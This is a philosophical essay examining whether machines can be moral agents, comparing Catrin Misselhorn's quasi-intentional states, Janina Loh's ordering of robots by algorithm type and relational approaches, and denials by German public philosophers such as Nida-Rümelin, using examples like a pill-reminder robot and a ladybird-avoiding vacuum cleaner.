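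A clerk in another city could likewise follow the reminder robot's table, with four coloured lights for the inputs and two buttons for the outputs, without learning that tablets are involved. A critic of Searle might reply that the clerk is only one component, like a neuron in a brain, and that the question is whether the whole arrangement understands anything. That reply is hard to take seriously for a four-state robot, but it is more plausible for a system with billions of parts.

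Misselhorn leaves the matter open. She argues that if Searle is right, machines cannot really have mental states, but they might still have states that are functionally equivalent to them. These are quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Unlike real beliefs and desires, they involve no phenomenal consciousness, so having them doesn't feel like anything, and they have only derived intentionality, which comes from programmers and users.

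If the maker of Frau Vogel's robot sold the same device for biscuit tins, to remind people to eat in the morning, the state that used to be about tablets would be about biscuits, even though the wiring was the same. A person's belief that her tablets are due stays about tablets however other people label her.

*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* takes a position close to Searle's. It argues that the words produced by large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, lack meaning because the systems cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions. But it also grants that people can acquire true beliefs and even knowledge from these words. Similarly, Frau Vogel can learn from the lamp that she has forgotten her tablets even if the lamp means nothing to the robot.

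Misselhorn borrows the prefix "quasi" from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who used it for emotional reactions to fiction. Readers who weep for Anna Karenina have what Walton calls a quasi-emotion. Their sadness feels like real sadness and affects the body in the same way, but they do not believe that Anna exists. Misselhorn herself says that the case of machines is the reverse. The reader has the feeling without a belief that would normally accompany it, while the robot has a state that functions as a belief but has no feeling. The robot's state also leads it to act, unlike the reader's sadness, so it reminds Frau Vogel without feeling anything about her health.

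The analogy is therefore useful mainly as a warning against reading "quasi" as "almost". A quasi-belief may guide behaviour more reliably than many human beliefs do, and adding more memory to the machine would not turn it into a real belief. On Searle's view, it lacks something that a better program cannot supply.

David Chalmers has since used the same terms in another sense. *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* argues that users of language models talk to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He means only that one can interpret their behaviour as that of a believer. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, notes that Chalmers readily admits that this definition is a stipulation. The definition leaves open whether the models also have real beliefs. A machine that played back recordings could have quasi-beliefs in Chalmers's sense if it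 behaved suitably, but Misselhorn would have to look inside it before attributing any to it. Philosophers have begun to look inside language models, for example Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, and Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*.

### How much has to be inside the machine?

Misselhorn considers a position between Dennett's and Fodor's most fruitful for design. She thinks Dennett makes moral agency too easy for machines, while Fodor's computational theory, which reduces the mind to a program, makes it extremely difficult. She says quasi-intentional states seem to be sufficient for an explicit moral agent. She therefore rejects the argument that a machine without consciousness or free will cannot be any kind of moral agent, because it shows at most that the machine is not a full moral agent.

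This rules out a good deal on both sides, but it leaves open how rich the inner states must be. If the two memory cells in Frau Vogel's robot count as a quasi-belief and a quasi-desire, the requirement is hardly stricter than Dennett's, and many kitchen appliances could meet it. If they don't count, Misselhorn needs to say what more a machine must have. It would be sensible to require that the states combine with many others. A carer who thinks that the tablets are due can infer that the box should be lighter by tomorrow or that Frau Vogel is probably skipping them on purpose, and can take into account that the pharmacy closes at noon on Saturday. The robot's belief-like state leads only to a spoken sentence or a flashing lamp.

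Misselhorn could accept this addition and still keep her graded view of agency. It would also explain why a larger system might be a much better candidate than the robot, even if both had only derived intentionality.

Misselhorn seems inconsistent about whether machines have intentionality. In the handbook chapter, she grants them quasi-intentional states, but in her essay from the same year on systems in between humans and artefacts, she says that they lack intentionality. The conditions for full moral agency that Misselhorn (2018) listed in her talk *Programmierte Moral* are universality, consciousness, free will, and moral reflection and justification, and do not include intentionality.

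The two statements are compatible if "intentionality" without a qualifier means the original kind, which does not come from anyone else's interpretation. Machines lack that kind, but some of their states can still have the derived kind. The handbook chapter must also be read this way, because a few paragraphs after introducing quasi-intentional states it says that functional moral agents do not meet the condition of intentionality for moral responsibility. It would be clearer to specify each time which kind machines lack, since a reader who knows only the essay could easily conclude that a machine's states are about nothing and so could not function as beliefs.

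### Emotions and narrow domains

Misselhorn concedes that functional relations capture only the cognitive side of morality, and emotions only as far as one can model them without the feeling. An engineer could give the reminder robot a state that has some of the effects of guilt. After upsetting Frau Vogel, it might apologise, speak more quietly for a week and avoid repeating what it had said. It still would not feel guilty, and Misselhorn says that artificial moral agents have so far felt neither compassion nor the guilt that torments people after they do wrong.

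How much this matters depends on the role one gives to feelings in morality. Someone who thinks compassion is useful mainly because it draws attention to suffering can accept a substitute that does the same, but someone who thinks caring about a person is partly a feeling cannot. Misselhorn is not entirely settled on this point. She argues that the lack of consciousness does not rule out functional moral agency, but later remarks that moral emotions involve consciousness and says the crucial question is whether functional moral agency is achievable without it. Her answer seems to be yes, but only for the part of morality that consists in processing information.

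She also says that functional moral agents have so far had at most some of the functional relations found in full moral agents, and that their moral reasoning is highly specific to one domain. If Frau Vogel leaves her tablets in the box because her sister died in the night, the robot will still remind her every half hour. It has no state for grief, so it cannot take grief into account when it weighs health against peace. A human carer with little training would understand that the tablets can wait a little, or that someone should sit with her while she takes them.

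### The chatbot that outlives humanity

Misselhorn illustrates a limit of functional moral agency with a case from her book *Künstliche Intelligenz und Empathie*. A chatbot recognises when someone is in a mental crisis and offers help, which she considers a basic form of functional moral agency. If humanity died out while the chatbot kept working, Misselhorn says, it would no longer be an artificial moral agent, because nobody would be left to ascribe that status to it or to interpret the pixels on its display. The last surviving human would still be a full moral agent, because full moral agents have their status intrinsically, while the status of functional ones depends on human purposes and interpretations.

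The extinction in the example changes two things at once. Nobody is left to interpret the chatbot, and nobody is left in a crisis for it to help. A beetle-sparing robot vacuum cleaner that still has power is an easier case to judge. It goes on cleaning the empty house, and when ladybirds get in through a broken window, it detects them and drives round them. No one needs to read a display for the ladybirds to survive. The machine still has everything that made it an agent before the extinction, including the states that functioned as a belief and a desire.

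It would be strange if the machine had stopped acting because of a change that it could not detect and that did not affect what it did. Agency, as Misselhorn introduced it, is about the difference between what something does and what merely happens to it, and this difference does not seem to depend on whether anyone recognizes it. Spiders, for example, walked across forest floors long before there were people to call them agents. Money does depend on people, since a banknote is no longer money once nobody is left to accept it, although the paper is the same.

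Misselhorn may not disagree about agency as such, since she says only that the chatbot would lose the status of a *moral* agent. In *Artificial Systems* (2022), a reply to the philosopher Jörg Noller, she writes that people categorise artificial systems as agents because of their degree of autonomy and intelligence, and that the distinction between agents and artefacts is deeply rooted in the human conceptual scheme. That scheme would disappear along with humanity, but the systems' autonomy and intelligence would not. On this reading, the vacuum cleaner remains an agent, and only its status as a moral agent is in doubt.

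There is a case for treating the moral part differently, since "ladybird" is a moral category for the machine only because its makers treated it as one. But this dependence is on the people who built the machine, and the fact that they built it remains true after they die. Derived intentionality has to come from somewhere, but it doesn't obviously need to be continually renewed. Egyptian hieroglyphs, for example, did not become meaningless during the well over a thousand years when nobody could read them.

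Misselhorn's argument from the variety of functionalisms does not close this gap. She observes that functional analysis is relative to the type of functionalism one chooses, and infers that functional moral agency depends on human purposes and interpretations. But a train's speed is also relative. The train moves at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and is at rest relative to a passenger's suitcase, and both facts would be true even if nobody measured them. Similarly, Frau Vogel's robot either meets the standards of analytic functionalism or does not, whether or not a philosopher applies them.

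Even philosophers who tie belief closely to interpretation can avoid the conclusion about extinction. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne finds in Dennett and Davidson the idea that there is no gap between our best judgements of what someone believes and what that person does believe. He illustrates this with an Ideal Interpreter, an idealised human being. An interpretivist can ask what such an interpreter *would* say about the chatbot, and the answer does not change when the last actual human dies. Misselhorn's verdict therefore makes the machine more dependent on observers than this form of interpretivism does, even though she criticises Dennett for neglecting what is inside the machine.

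She can consistently require both that a machine contain states with the right role and that people give those states their content. A banknote likewise needs both the right paper and printing and people who accept it. The first requirement still excludes a machine that plays back recordings, however many people treat it as a moral agent. But the combination leaves her open to the objection that the interpreters contribute more than the machine does. Noller (2022) presses a related point against her in *Robots, Emotions, and Interobjectivity*. He proposes to think of artificial intelligence as functions that depend for their existence on the human subjects who conceive them, coordinate them and set their goals, rather than as individual machines with abilities of their own.

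Misselhorn replies that Noller's view would erase the difference between agents and processes, which people rely on to understand themselves and responsibility. She wants to keep humans and objects at the two ends of a spectrum and add artificial agents in between. The extinction case makes her reply harder to defend, because if a chatbot's moral agency vanishes as soon as nobody interprets the chatbot, Noller can say that the agency always belonged to the chatbot and its human interpreters together.

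Misselhorn could give up her verdict on the chatbot and keep nearly all the rest of her account. Quasi-beliefs would still lack consciousness, and their content would still come from the people who made or used the machine, but the machine would retain them for as long as it ran.

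## How does Janina Loh ascribe agency to robots?

Loh takes most of their account of machine agency from Wallach and Allen, including the levels of operational, functional and full morality and the idea that a machine can function as an agent without having an agent's mind. Loh adds a distinction between four kinds of autonomy, which limits the level a machine can reach, and orders machines by the type of algorithm they run. In the 2019 book *Roboterethik*, Loh also presents a rival approach that does not locate agency inside the machine.

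### Treating a machine as if it understood

Loh reports that Wallach and Allen suggest ascribing moral agency to all beings that get into situations requiring a moral decision. Their example is a driverless train that stops whenever there are people on the track, even though the abrupt halt might injure passengers. Loh writes that the train "judges", putting the verb in quotation marks.

In a 2018 article for the technology-law journal InTeR, Loh adds a harder case. A self-driving ambulance is taking a badly injured teenager to hospital when another teenager steps into the road. If it brakes, the patient will die, and if it drives on, the pedestrian will. Either course rests on a moral principle. From the outside, the ambulance's situation resembles one that a human driver could face. Loh considers this resemblance enough to make it reasonable to ask whether robots are moral agents, but does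 not infer from it that the ambulance acts morally in the genuine sense.

A buffer at the end of a railway line stops trains that might otherwise run people over, but nobody thinks that it judges anything. Loh's account therefore also requires functional equivalence. Wallach and Allen write that computers might function "as if they understand the meaning of symbols" without any human understanding. *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* considers how far a machine's abilities do the job that the corresponding human abilities do when people evaluate an action morally, regardless of whether the machine is really intelligent or conscious.

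In InTeR, Loh compares the "as if" to Kant's regulative ideas. For Kant, scientists should study nature as if it formed a single ordered whole, although they can never prove that it does. Somebody who treats a robot as if it understood an instruction likewise makes no claim about what goes on inside it. In the 2017 article, Loh also explains the idea with Dennett's intentional stance. Loh is therefore closer to Dennett than Misselhorn is, because Misselhorn requires something inside the machine to play the role of a belief.

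Loh points out that people do something similar with one another when they assume, without any guarantee, that others have reason, consciousness and free will. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands proof before ascribing an ability. But saying that a robot behaves as if it were in pain is a weaker claim than saying that a neighbour is in pain, because it could still be true if the robot felt nothing.

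The "as if" also applies to "action". In the book's introduction, Loh writes that an intention separates an action from instinct or mere behaviour. If a robot has only the functional equivalent of an intention, by this standard it performs only the functional equivalent of an action, which is less than the phrase "moral agent" suggests.

Loh treats feelings in the same way. Loh distinguishes perceptual empathy, in which seeing an emotion triggers a matching reaction, from imaginative empathy, which requires putting oneself in another's place. Small children and chimpanzees have perceptual empathy. Loh thinks robots could have an equivalent in the form of an automatic reaction pattern, and that researchers have already produced a rudimentary version. Imaginative empathy has so far developed only in humans growing up among others, and it plays a part in more complex moral judgements.

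### Darwall's four kinds of autonomy

Wallach and Allen see the transition from functional morality to full moral agency as gradual. Janina Loh doubts that machines can reach full moral agency, because it is hard to imagine a functional equivalent of what Harry Frankfurt calls second-order volitions. A smoker has one if she wants her wish to stop, rather than her craving, to determine what she does. Loh draws on the philosopher Stephen Darwall to say more exactly what machines lack. They credit the idea of using Darwall to Wulf Loh, their co-author on self-driving cars.

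Darwall distinguishes four uses of the word "autonomy". Personal autonomy is the ability to form values, goals and ultimate ends. Moral autonomy is the ability to reflect on one's own moral principles. A being has rational autonomy if it acts on the weightiest reasons, and agential autonomy if its behaviour is a genuine action that external factors do not completely determine. According to *Responsibility and Robot Ethics*, machines can have functional equivalents of rational and agential autonomy, but for the foreseeable future only humans will have personal and moral autonomy.

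Suppose an engineer gives Frau Vogel's reminder robot a program that assigns weights to her health and her peace and does whatever carries more weight. The program would represent the weightiest reason, which is what Loh requires for an equivalent of rational autonomy. The robot would still lack personal autonomy, because it did not choose health and peace as its values. It would also lack moral autonomy, because it cannot ask itself whether it is right to nag her about her tablets.

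For agential autonomy, Loh requires that a machine be able to change its internal states without an external stimulus. Even an alarm clock set the night before meets this requirement when it changes state at seven in the morning. Since an alarm clock does not perform the equivalent of a genuine action, the requirement can be at most one part of a test for such action.

Loh says that Darwall's distinction makes it possible to draw "a clear line" between human and artificial agency. Loh presents this as a supplement to Wallach and Allen's scheme, but it changes the scheme substantially. On a gradual scale, every improvement brings a machine a little closer to a human being, whereas on Loh's version a machine could become steadily better at weighing reasons without getting any closer to choosing its own ends. Misselhorn denies machines much the same abilities. But Loh speaks of the foreseeable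 future, so Loh's line is a forecast about technology and does not prove that no machine could ever cross it.

### Sorting robots by algorithm

Loh also looks for the difference between operational and functional machines in the machines' programs. Loh first proposed an ordering in 2016, while still publishing as Janina Sombetzki, and one of the clearest versions is in InTeR. The ordering rests on a distinction from computer science between *determined* and *deterministic* algorithms.

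A program that puts a shuffled pack of cards in order is deterministic if it always compares the same cards in the same sequence when it starts from the same shuffle. A program that chooses at random which cards to compare next, but always ends with the same ordered pack, is determined but not deterministic, because its result is fixed while its steps can vary. A program that deals a random hand is non-determined, because its result can vary. Every deterministic algorithm is also determined, but the reverse does not hold.

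| Type of algorithm | Output from the same input | Steps | Level according to Loh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | always the same | always the same | below operational, close to a hammer |
| Determined but not deterministic | always the same | can vary | operational |
| Non-determined | can vary | can vary | functional |

Loh reasons that a machine with deterministic algorithms has no leeway, let alone an ability to learn. Algorithms with free steps give a machine a little leeway, and those with an open result give it more. Because a robot usually combines many algorithms, Loh ranks machines by the kind they mainly run on. Loh anticipates the objection that even a non-determined machine can only do what its program allows, but in InTeR they call this trivial, because human beings cannot do everything either.

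Loh applies the scheme to two robots from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kismet is a robot head that can move its ears, eyes and lips, babble simple noises and respond to voices. Wallach and Allen class it as an operational moral agent, and Loh agrees, though with some difficulty. Kismet knows almost nothing about the consequences of its actions, and its users control it completely, so calling it responsible would be like calling an infant or an animal responsible.

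The robot Cog can handle objects. After several attempts to move a toy car, it pushes the car only from the front or from behind, because the car does not roll when pushed from the side. Nobody programmed this solution. *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* therefore ranks Cog as a weak functional agent, or at least as a very strong operational one, comparable to a very young child.

Loh places driver-assistance systems below Cog. These systems may communicate and judge at least as well as Cog, but their developers strictly limit their autonomy, for good reasons. Loh writes that they cannot learn and lack non-determined algorithms. This was a simplification even then, since developers were already training neural networks to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles. However, a car on the road need not keep learning from each journey.

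The examples fit the ordering less neatly than Loh's summary suggests. In InTeR, Loh says that Kismet's algorithms lead only to "deterministic" results. If this means that the steps are fixed too, Kismet belongs with the hammer, but Loh still calls it operational. In the 2017 article, Loh says that Kismet probably runs on algorithms that are determined but not deterministic, or even on purely deterministic ones, and that Cog's are perhaps non-determined. Loh seems to infer the type of algorithm from the robot's behaviour, in which case the robots are only illustrations of the ordering and cannot confirm it.

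The medical ethics program MedEthEx, which uses the principles of the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, is a further difficulty. In InTeR, Loh agrees with Wallach and Allen that it is a functional moral agent, citing its greater judgement, knowledge and autonomy but not its type of algorithm. Yet an adviser that recommended treatment one day and no treatment the next, given the same facts, would be a bad adviser. Loh also argues that moral action requires experience and a sense of the situation, which an artificial system can acquire only through a body, and MedEthEx, unlike Cog, has none.

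### A frozen network and a throw of the dice

The ordering has a more serious problem with two kinds of program that Loh does not discuss. One is a trained neural network that runs without randomness. Suppose developers show a network many pictures of carpets and adjust its internal numbers until it can tell ladybirds from crumbs. They then freeze the numbers and install the network in a robot vacuum cleaner. The same picture now always produces the same result, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. On Loh's scheme, the network is deterministic and therefore close to a hammer. But it learned to recognise ladybirds from examples, without anyone writing down rules, much as Cog learned to push the toy car.

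The developers could change the network's level with a single setting. When it gives a 90 per cent probability of a ladybird, they could have it draw its answer at random, so that it outputs "ladybird" nine times out of ten and "crumb" once. It would then be non-determined and would rise from the lowest level to the functional one, but it would also be less accurate. If nine in ten such pictures show ladybirds, a network that always outputs "ladybird" is right 90 per cent of the time, while one that draws its answer at random is right only 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

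Loh might reply that the training counts too. Developers usually begin with random numbers and present the examples in random order, so the training as a whole is non-determined. But then the network would be a functional agent while it was learning and little more than a tool once it had finished. Training doesn't require chance either. If developers fix the starting numbers and the order of the examples, the same training will produce the same network again. Loh is therefore wrong to claim that the ability to learn requires at least some non-determined algorithms.

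On a more charitable reading, "input" means only what the machine receives at the moment. A learning machine then counts as non-determined because its past has changed it, so it responds differently to the same toy car on Friday than it did on Monday. This reading fits Cog well, but it also fits a lamp with a push button, since the same press turns the lamp on or off depending on whether it is already on.

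The second program would make a vacuum cleaner generate a random number whenever it touches something, then drive round the obstacle if the number is even and straight on if it is odd. The same input can produce different outputs, so the ordering, taken literally, places the vacuum cleaner at the functional level, above a driver-assistance system, even though it cannot tell a ladybird from a chair leg.

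On Loh's description, a machine can reach functional morality by being more autonomous than an operational agent, more sensitive to values, or both. High autonomy alone would therefore be enough, so it would not help Loh to answer that the type of algorithm measures only autonomy and that Wallach and Allen also require sensitivity to values.

Chance does not make anything autonomous. The 2017 article implies this where Loh explains Misselhorn's view that autonomy is determination by the agent itself. A man who tosses a coin to decide whether to visit his mother is no more autonomous than one who goes because he wants to see her, and if anything he has given up some control. Loh's ranking of agents by their algorithms conflicts with this view because it treats a result that is not fixed in advance as the sign of a higher agent.

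The same article contains the basis for a better measure of leeway than randomness. It cites the French philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who held that a mechanism with more degrees of freedom is less bound to a particular purpose. Loh compares a robot that only lays the table and loads the dishwasher with one that also plants flower beds, gives foot massages and suggests what to wear. The versatile robot needs much more room to adapt, whether or not it would act the same way again in identical circumstances. By this measure, a frozen network could rank high if it coped with many kinds of situation, and the dice-throwing vacuum cleaner would rank near the bottom. Loh uses the comparison only to explain why a versatile robot needs both preset values and the ability to learn from its users.

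### Moral patients and "Mathenozentrismus"

In 2017, Loh wrote that one could not expect robots to be moral agents in the foreseeable future, because engineers could simulate autonomy and ethical sensitivity only in a weakly functional or merely operational sense. Loh concluded that almost all questions at the time about robots in industry, service and war concerned them as moral patients.

Loh uses "moral patient" in a weak sense. Philosophers often reserve the term for beings that can suffer or otherwise have a good of their own. Loh also counts expensive cars, smartphones and houses as bearers of value, even if their value is only instrumental, meaning that they are valuable for something else. A driver-assistance system is a moral patient in this sense, but this does not imply that anybody could wrong the system by switching it off.

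Loh suggests that one could add "mathenocentrism" (*Mathenozentrismus*, from a Greek word for learning) to biocentrism and similar views. It would give everything that can learn intrinsic value, the value a thing has for its own sake. Learning machines would belong in the upper range of functional morality. Machines whose algorithms are determined but not deterministic would have a high instrumental value instead.

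Loh qualifies this proposal with a "perhaps". The proposal has the same problem as the ordering by algorithm. If machines with non-determined algorithms have intrinsic value, the ladybird network would gain that value when its developers turned on random drawing and lose it when they turned random drawing off. Making the ability to learn the only criterion would avoid this, but then a spam filter that adapts to its owner's mail would have intrinsic value, and one would need a reason to delete it.

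Neither the 2017 article nor *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* explains why learning should confer intrinsic value. Pathocentrism has an obvious answer to the same question about the capacity to suffer, because suffering is bad for the one who suffers. It is much less clear that anything is good or bad for a learning system such as a spam filter. A defender of mathenocentrism might say that a learning system develops in a direction of its own, but would need much more argument to show that this gives it intrinsic value.

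### From capacities to relations

In the 2019 book, Loh divides robot ethics into three fields. Approaches in the third field question the division into moral agents and moral patients. Loh's plan for this part of the book loosely follows *The Machine Question* by the American philosopher David Gunkel. Loh calls the approaches in the two older fields "exclusive" and those in the third "inclusive", and ends the book with a plea for an inclusive and critical discourse.

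Exclusive approaches take the human being as the standard and count a being as an agent if it has certain abilities, such as reason or free will. *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* traces this way of thinking back to Alcmaeon, a Greek thinker of around 500 BC who held that other creatures perceive but only humans understand. Misselhorn's account is exclusive, and so is Loh's own use of Wallach, Allen and Darwall.

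Loh has two main objections to such lists. The first is that nobody can be certain that a being has the listed abilities, or even that humans have free will. The second is that racists and sexists often exclude people by denying that they have certain characteristics. The second objection is a good reason for suspicion, but it does not show that every list is wrong. People who denied that women could reason were mistaken about women, and one can say so while still thinking that reason matters. The first objection also has a weakness, because shared biology gives people some evidence about other humans that they do not have about a vacuum cleaner.

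In inclusive approaches, agency and abilities such as autonomy and judgement arise from interaction between several human and nonhuman parties rather than belonging to a single subject. Loh associates these approaches with Donna Haraway, a theorist of science and technology, and Karen Barad, a physicist and philosopher who speaks of "intra-action" because the parties do not exist as finished agents before they act together. In a 2020 review of Loh's book, Jascha Bareis counts Loh among the inclusive thinkers too.

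*Responsibility and Robot Ethics* discusses an argument by the anthropologist F. Allan Hanson. Two people want to kill someone, and one of them chases the victim into the road, where a car runs the victim over. Without the car, they could not have killed the victim in this way. Hanson concludes that the agent is the whole combination of people and car, which he calls an extended agency. He adds that it must include a human, because only humans contribute a will. Loh objects that Hanson thereby relies on the individual abilities he had set out to leave behind.

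The criticism is consistent, but Hanson had a reason for his concession. If no party needs a will, a landslide that pushes a car onto a pedestrian would seem to be an extended agent too. An inclusive theory has to exclude such cases, and the obvious way is to require that at least one party have a certain ability.

The inclusive approach ascribes agency more widely than the exclusive one, since it gives machines a share in it whether or not they have beliefs, desires or even sensors. But it is less informative for the dispute about machines, because it does not distinguish a machine that recognises a pedestrian from one that doesn't. The car in Hanson's example is an ordinary one, and it takes part in the murder just as fully as a self-driving car would. Anyone who wants to say that the ladybird-sparing vacuum cleaner does something that a broom cannot still needs a graded account of abilities.

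Perhaps for this reason, Loh does not simply replace one approach with the other. *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* appeared in the same year as the book and keeps the ordering by algorithm and mathenocentrism, even though it criticises all views that put one kind of being at the centre. It also reports the objection that inclusive thinkers blur useful concepts. Loh replies that these approaches aim to make people aware of the harm that particular versions of the distinction between subjects and objects have done, not to abolish the distinction itself.

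Loh was still using the three fields four years later. In *Social Robotics and the Good Life*, an anthology about emotional bonds with robots, Loh and Loh (2023) describe the third field as going beyond the dichotomy of agents and patients. Their introduction focuses on whether people can have good relationships with machines and does not sort the robots by algorithm. They note that people can become attached to a robot that is not a moral agent.

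Loh also discusses anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human traits in nonhuman things. The psychologist Sherry Turkle objects that humanlike robots create an illusion of relationship, whereas Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel regard anthropomorphism as a tool that can improve how people interact with robots. The dispute points to a practical risk in "as if" ascription. A philosopher can treat a care robot as if it understood without believing that it does, but a lonely person who talks to it every evening may come to believe it.

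### Are the thresholds too low?

Bareis, who works on technology assessment at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, likes the book but criticises its conditions for moral responsibility. Loh requires the ability to communicate, the ability to act autonomously, and judgement. Bareis thinks these conditions are very easy to meet, because algorithms already meet them. He argues that an algorithm communicates because it receives an input and produces an output. It has some room for decision, unlike a traffic light, because it searches through a space of possible solutions. A learning system also judges, because it constantly scores its own output. He asks whether this is enough for moral responsibility, and finds the definition functionalist and behaviourist in tone.

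His criticism concerns responsibility, not agency as such. But because the ability to act is one of the three conditions for responsibility, the criticism also affects how easily Loh lets machines count as agents.

Loh defines the abilities required for responsibility strictly enough that not every algorithm has them. In *Responsibility and Robot Ethics*, communication means being able to answer for what one has done, which a calculator does not do by displaying "12". Autonomy includes personhood, knowledge of the consequences and awareness of the context. Judgement includes reflection and depends on practices such as promising and trust. All these abilities come in degrees, and people need years to learn them. Loh concludes that nobody can yet ascribe responsibility to artificial systems.

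Bareis's suspicion is more justified given how Loh applies the definition. Loh is willing, at least for the sake of argument, to see a minimal form of judgement in Kismet's reactions to very simple questions. This is hard to avoid under functional equivalence, which lets a simulated ability stand in for a real one without specifying how good the simulation has to be. Loh never says what would be functionally equivalent to answering for an action. A machine that printed "I braked because of the child" after every emergency stop would produce the right words when there was a child, but it might also print them after braking for a plastic bag.

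Loh could set a stricter standard and still keep the "as if". They could require that the explanation come from the same process that led the machine to brake, and that the machine brake differently next time if somebody shows it that its reason was bad. A machine could meet both requirements without being conscious.

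## Do the denials by German public philosophers refute functional agency?

Bareis thinks that Loh lets machines qualify too easily, but he accepts that one can ask how far a machine meets the conditions. Some of the best-known philosophers in Germany reject the question itself. Julian Nida-Rümelin holds that machines have no mental states, Markus Gabriel that they do not think, and Richard David Precht that they have no will. The ethicist Karsten Weber has argued in an academic volume that machine ethics as a whole makes no sense.

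Misselhorn and Loh accept many of the premises behind these denials. The question is therefore whether a lack of genuine mental states would mean that machines do not act, or only that they are not full moral agents.

### Simulated minds

Nida-Rümelin is a philosopher in Munich and a former state minister for culture, and Nathalie Weidenfeld is a film theorist. In *Digital Humanism* (2022), the English version of a German book from 2018, they develop their view through films such as *Ex Machina* and *The Matrix*. They argue against "strong AI", which they define as the thesis that software has consciousness, makes decisions and pursues goals, and that it realises human abilities instead of merely simulating them. They suspect that people will one day regard this thesis as a modern form of animism, the belief that lifeless things have souls.

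This definition of strong AI combines properties that the functional accounts separate. Misselhorn thinks that a chess program makes decisions and pursues a goal, but she denies that it is conscious, so she accepts one part of strong AI and rejects another. An argument against strong AI as a whole affects her position only if it also works against the part she accepts.

The main argument runs roughly as follows:

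1. Having a mental state is not the same as behaving in a certain way.
2. Apart from their behaviour, nothing suggests that computers have mental states.
3. So computers only simulate mental states, however perfect the simulation is.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld support the first premise with the example of a dental patient who is in pain but keeps still so as not to disrupt the treatment. If pain were only behaviour, they argue, we would have to credit the phone assistant Siri with feelings, because it reacts as if it were disappointed or worried. They also use Thomas Nagel's argument that nobody could learn what it is like to be a bat by studying its brain, however closely, and they take this to count against identifying feelings with states of a brain or a computer.

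Pain suits the argument because it essentially feels like something, but a belief need not feel like anything. A woman who believes that the library closes at six still believes it when she is asleep. Misselhorn can accept all the points about dentists and bats, and she is not a behaviourist, since she cares how a system arrives at its behaviour. The argument supports the conclusion that machines feel nothing and are therefore not full moral agents. To show that machines do not act, it would also need the premise that acting requires feeling.

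Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also appeal to how people behave. They argue that nobody sheds a tear when a computer goes to the junkyard, so even those who claim in a philosophy seminar that humans and computers are indistinguishable do not live by that claim. They consider a computer a tool without desires or beliefs, though far more complex than a shovel. But this lack of grief shows only that people do not regard computers as moral patients. Companies sign contracts and close factories, yet nobody thinks that an insolvent company suffers when a court winds it up.

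Nida-Rümelin goes further in *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*. The short essay begins with Searle's Chinese Room and then takes up a more radical argument that Searle published ten years later. According to this argument, signs have meaning only because people agree on what they stand for. Even the claim that a computer processes signs according to rules is an interpretation, because physics describes only electrical states inside the machine, not grammar or algorithms. The computer itself is only a physical system, so it doesn't follow rules, let alone think.

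This argument is more serious than the one about the dentist, since it seems to remove the states Misselhorn needs. But a quasi-belief depends on the role a state plays, and everything that happens in the reminder robot when Frau Vogel opens her pillbox is physical. Physics has no term for "reminder" or "pump", yet hearts pumped blood long before anyone described them as pumps. The argument is a stronger objection to Fodor's computational view, which Misselhorn does not need.

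She and Nida-Rümelin are quite close on meaning, since she grants machines only derived intentionality, which depends on people. Nida-Rümelin concludes from this dependence that machines have no mental properties at all, whereas she concludes that they have them in a lesser, functional form.

### Does acting require an open outcome?

Another argument in *Digital Humanism* is directed at agency itself. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld hold that human beings are free because they can weigh reasons, which makes sense only if the result is not fixed beforehand. In their view, if somebody could predict every decision, or even just the probability of each possible one, there would be only behaviour and no agents. Software either follows fixed rules or adds chance, and they count neither as freedom, so they conclude that software behaves but does not act.

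If this argument is sound, Misselhorn is wrong about the chess program, but acting may not require that much. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld illustrate their point with a scene from *The Matrix* in which a program governs birds that pick up grain. They write that these birds do not act. They also say that the ability to decide on the basis of good reasons distinguishes humans from animals, so the argument seems to apply to real birds too. A blackbird that tugs at a worm, loses it and tries again would then not be acting. Anyone who finds that hard to believe is using a wider concept of action, and Misselhorn's is wide enough to include a spider.

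The premise about openness is also disputed. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld themselves report that compatibilism, the view that people can be free even if everything is determined, dominates philosophy today. They reject it because they think the author of a life must choose ends, not merely the best means to given ends. Misselhorn agrees that machines cannot choose their ends. But people often act without choosing theirs. A prisoner ordered to carry bricks across a yard did not choose the task and cannot quit, yet he acts when he takes the dry path instead of the muddy one.

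They are right about chance, though. Their example is Agent Smith, a program in *The Matrix* that learns to copy itself into other systems. They call it a chaotic system that is unpredictable because of randomness, not because it weighs reasons. This counts against Loh's ranking of machines by algorithm, but not against Misselhorn, who does not count chance in a machine's favour.

### Gödel, Popper and weak AI

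Misselhorn and Loh need only the weak thesis about AI, so it matters that Nida-Rümelin rejects a weak thesis as well. In his essay, "weak AI" means that computers could in principle simulate *all* human thinking and deciding, which he denies for two main reasons.

Nida-Rümelin draws on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. According to the theorem, any consistent formal system that is rich enough for arithmetic and whose axioms a machine could list contains statements that it can neither prove nor refute. Following the philosopher John Lucas, Nida-Rümelin takes this to show that insight is more than an algorithm. Lucas's reasoning assumes that a person can see the truth of a statement that the machine cannot prove. But the person would have to know that the machine's system is consistent, which may be impossible for anyone to know if the system is complicated.

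Nida-Rümelin also writes that even first-order predicate logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", does not allow algorithmic proof writing. This is true only in the sense that no program can determine for every formula whether a proof exists. If a formula is valid, a computer that works through all possible proofs one after another will eventually find a proof of it.

Nida-Rümelin's other reason comes from Karl Popper, who argued that anyone who could foresee a future discovery in full would already have made it. Nida-Rümelin concludes that genuine innovation is incompatible with a determined world. But Popper's argument concerns whether a discovery can be predicted, not whether it is determined. A pupil cannot write down the answer to a long division before she has worked it out, even though the answer is already determined.

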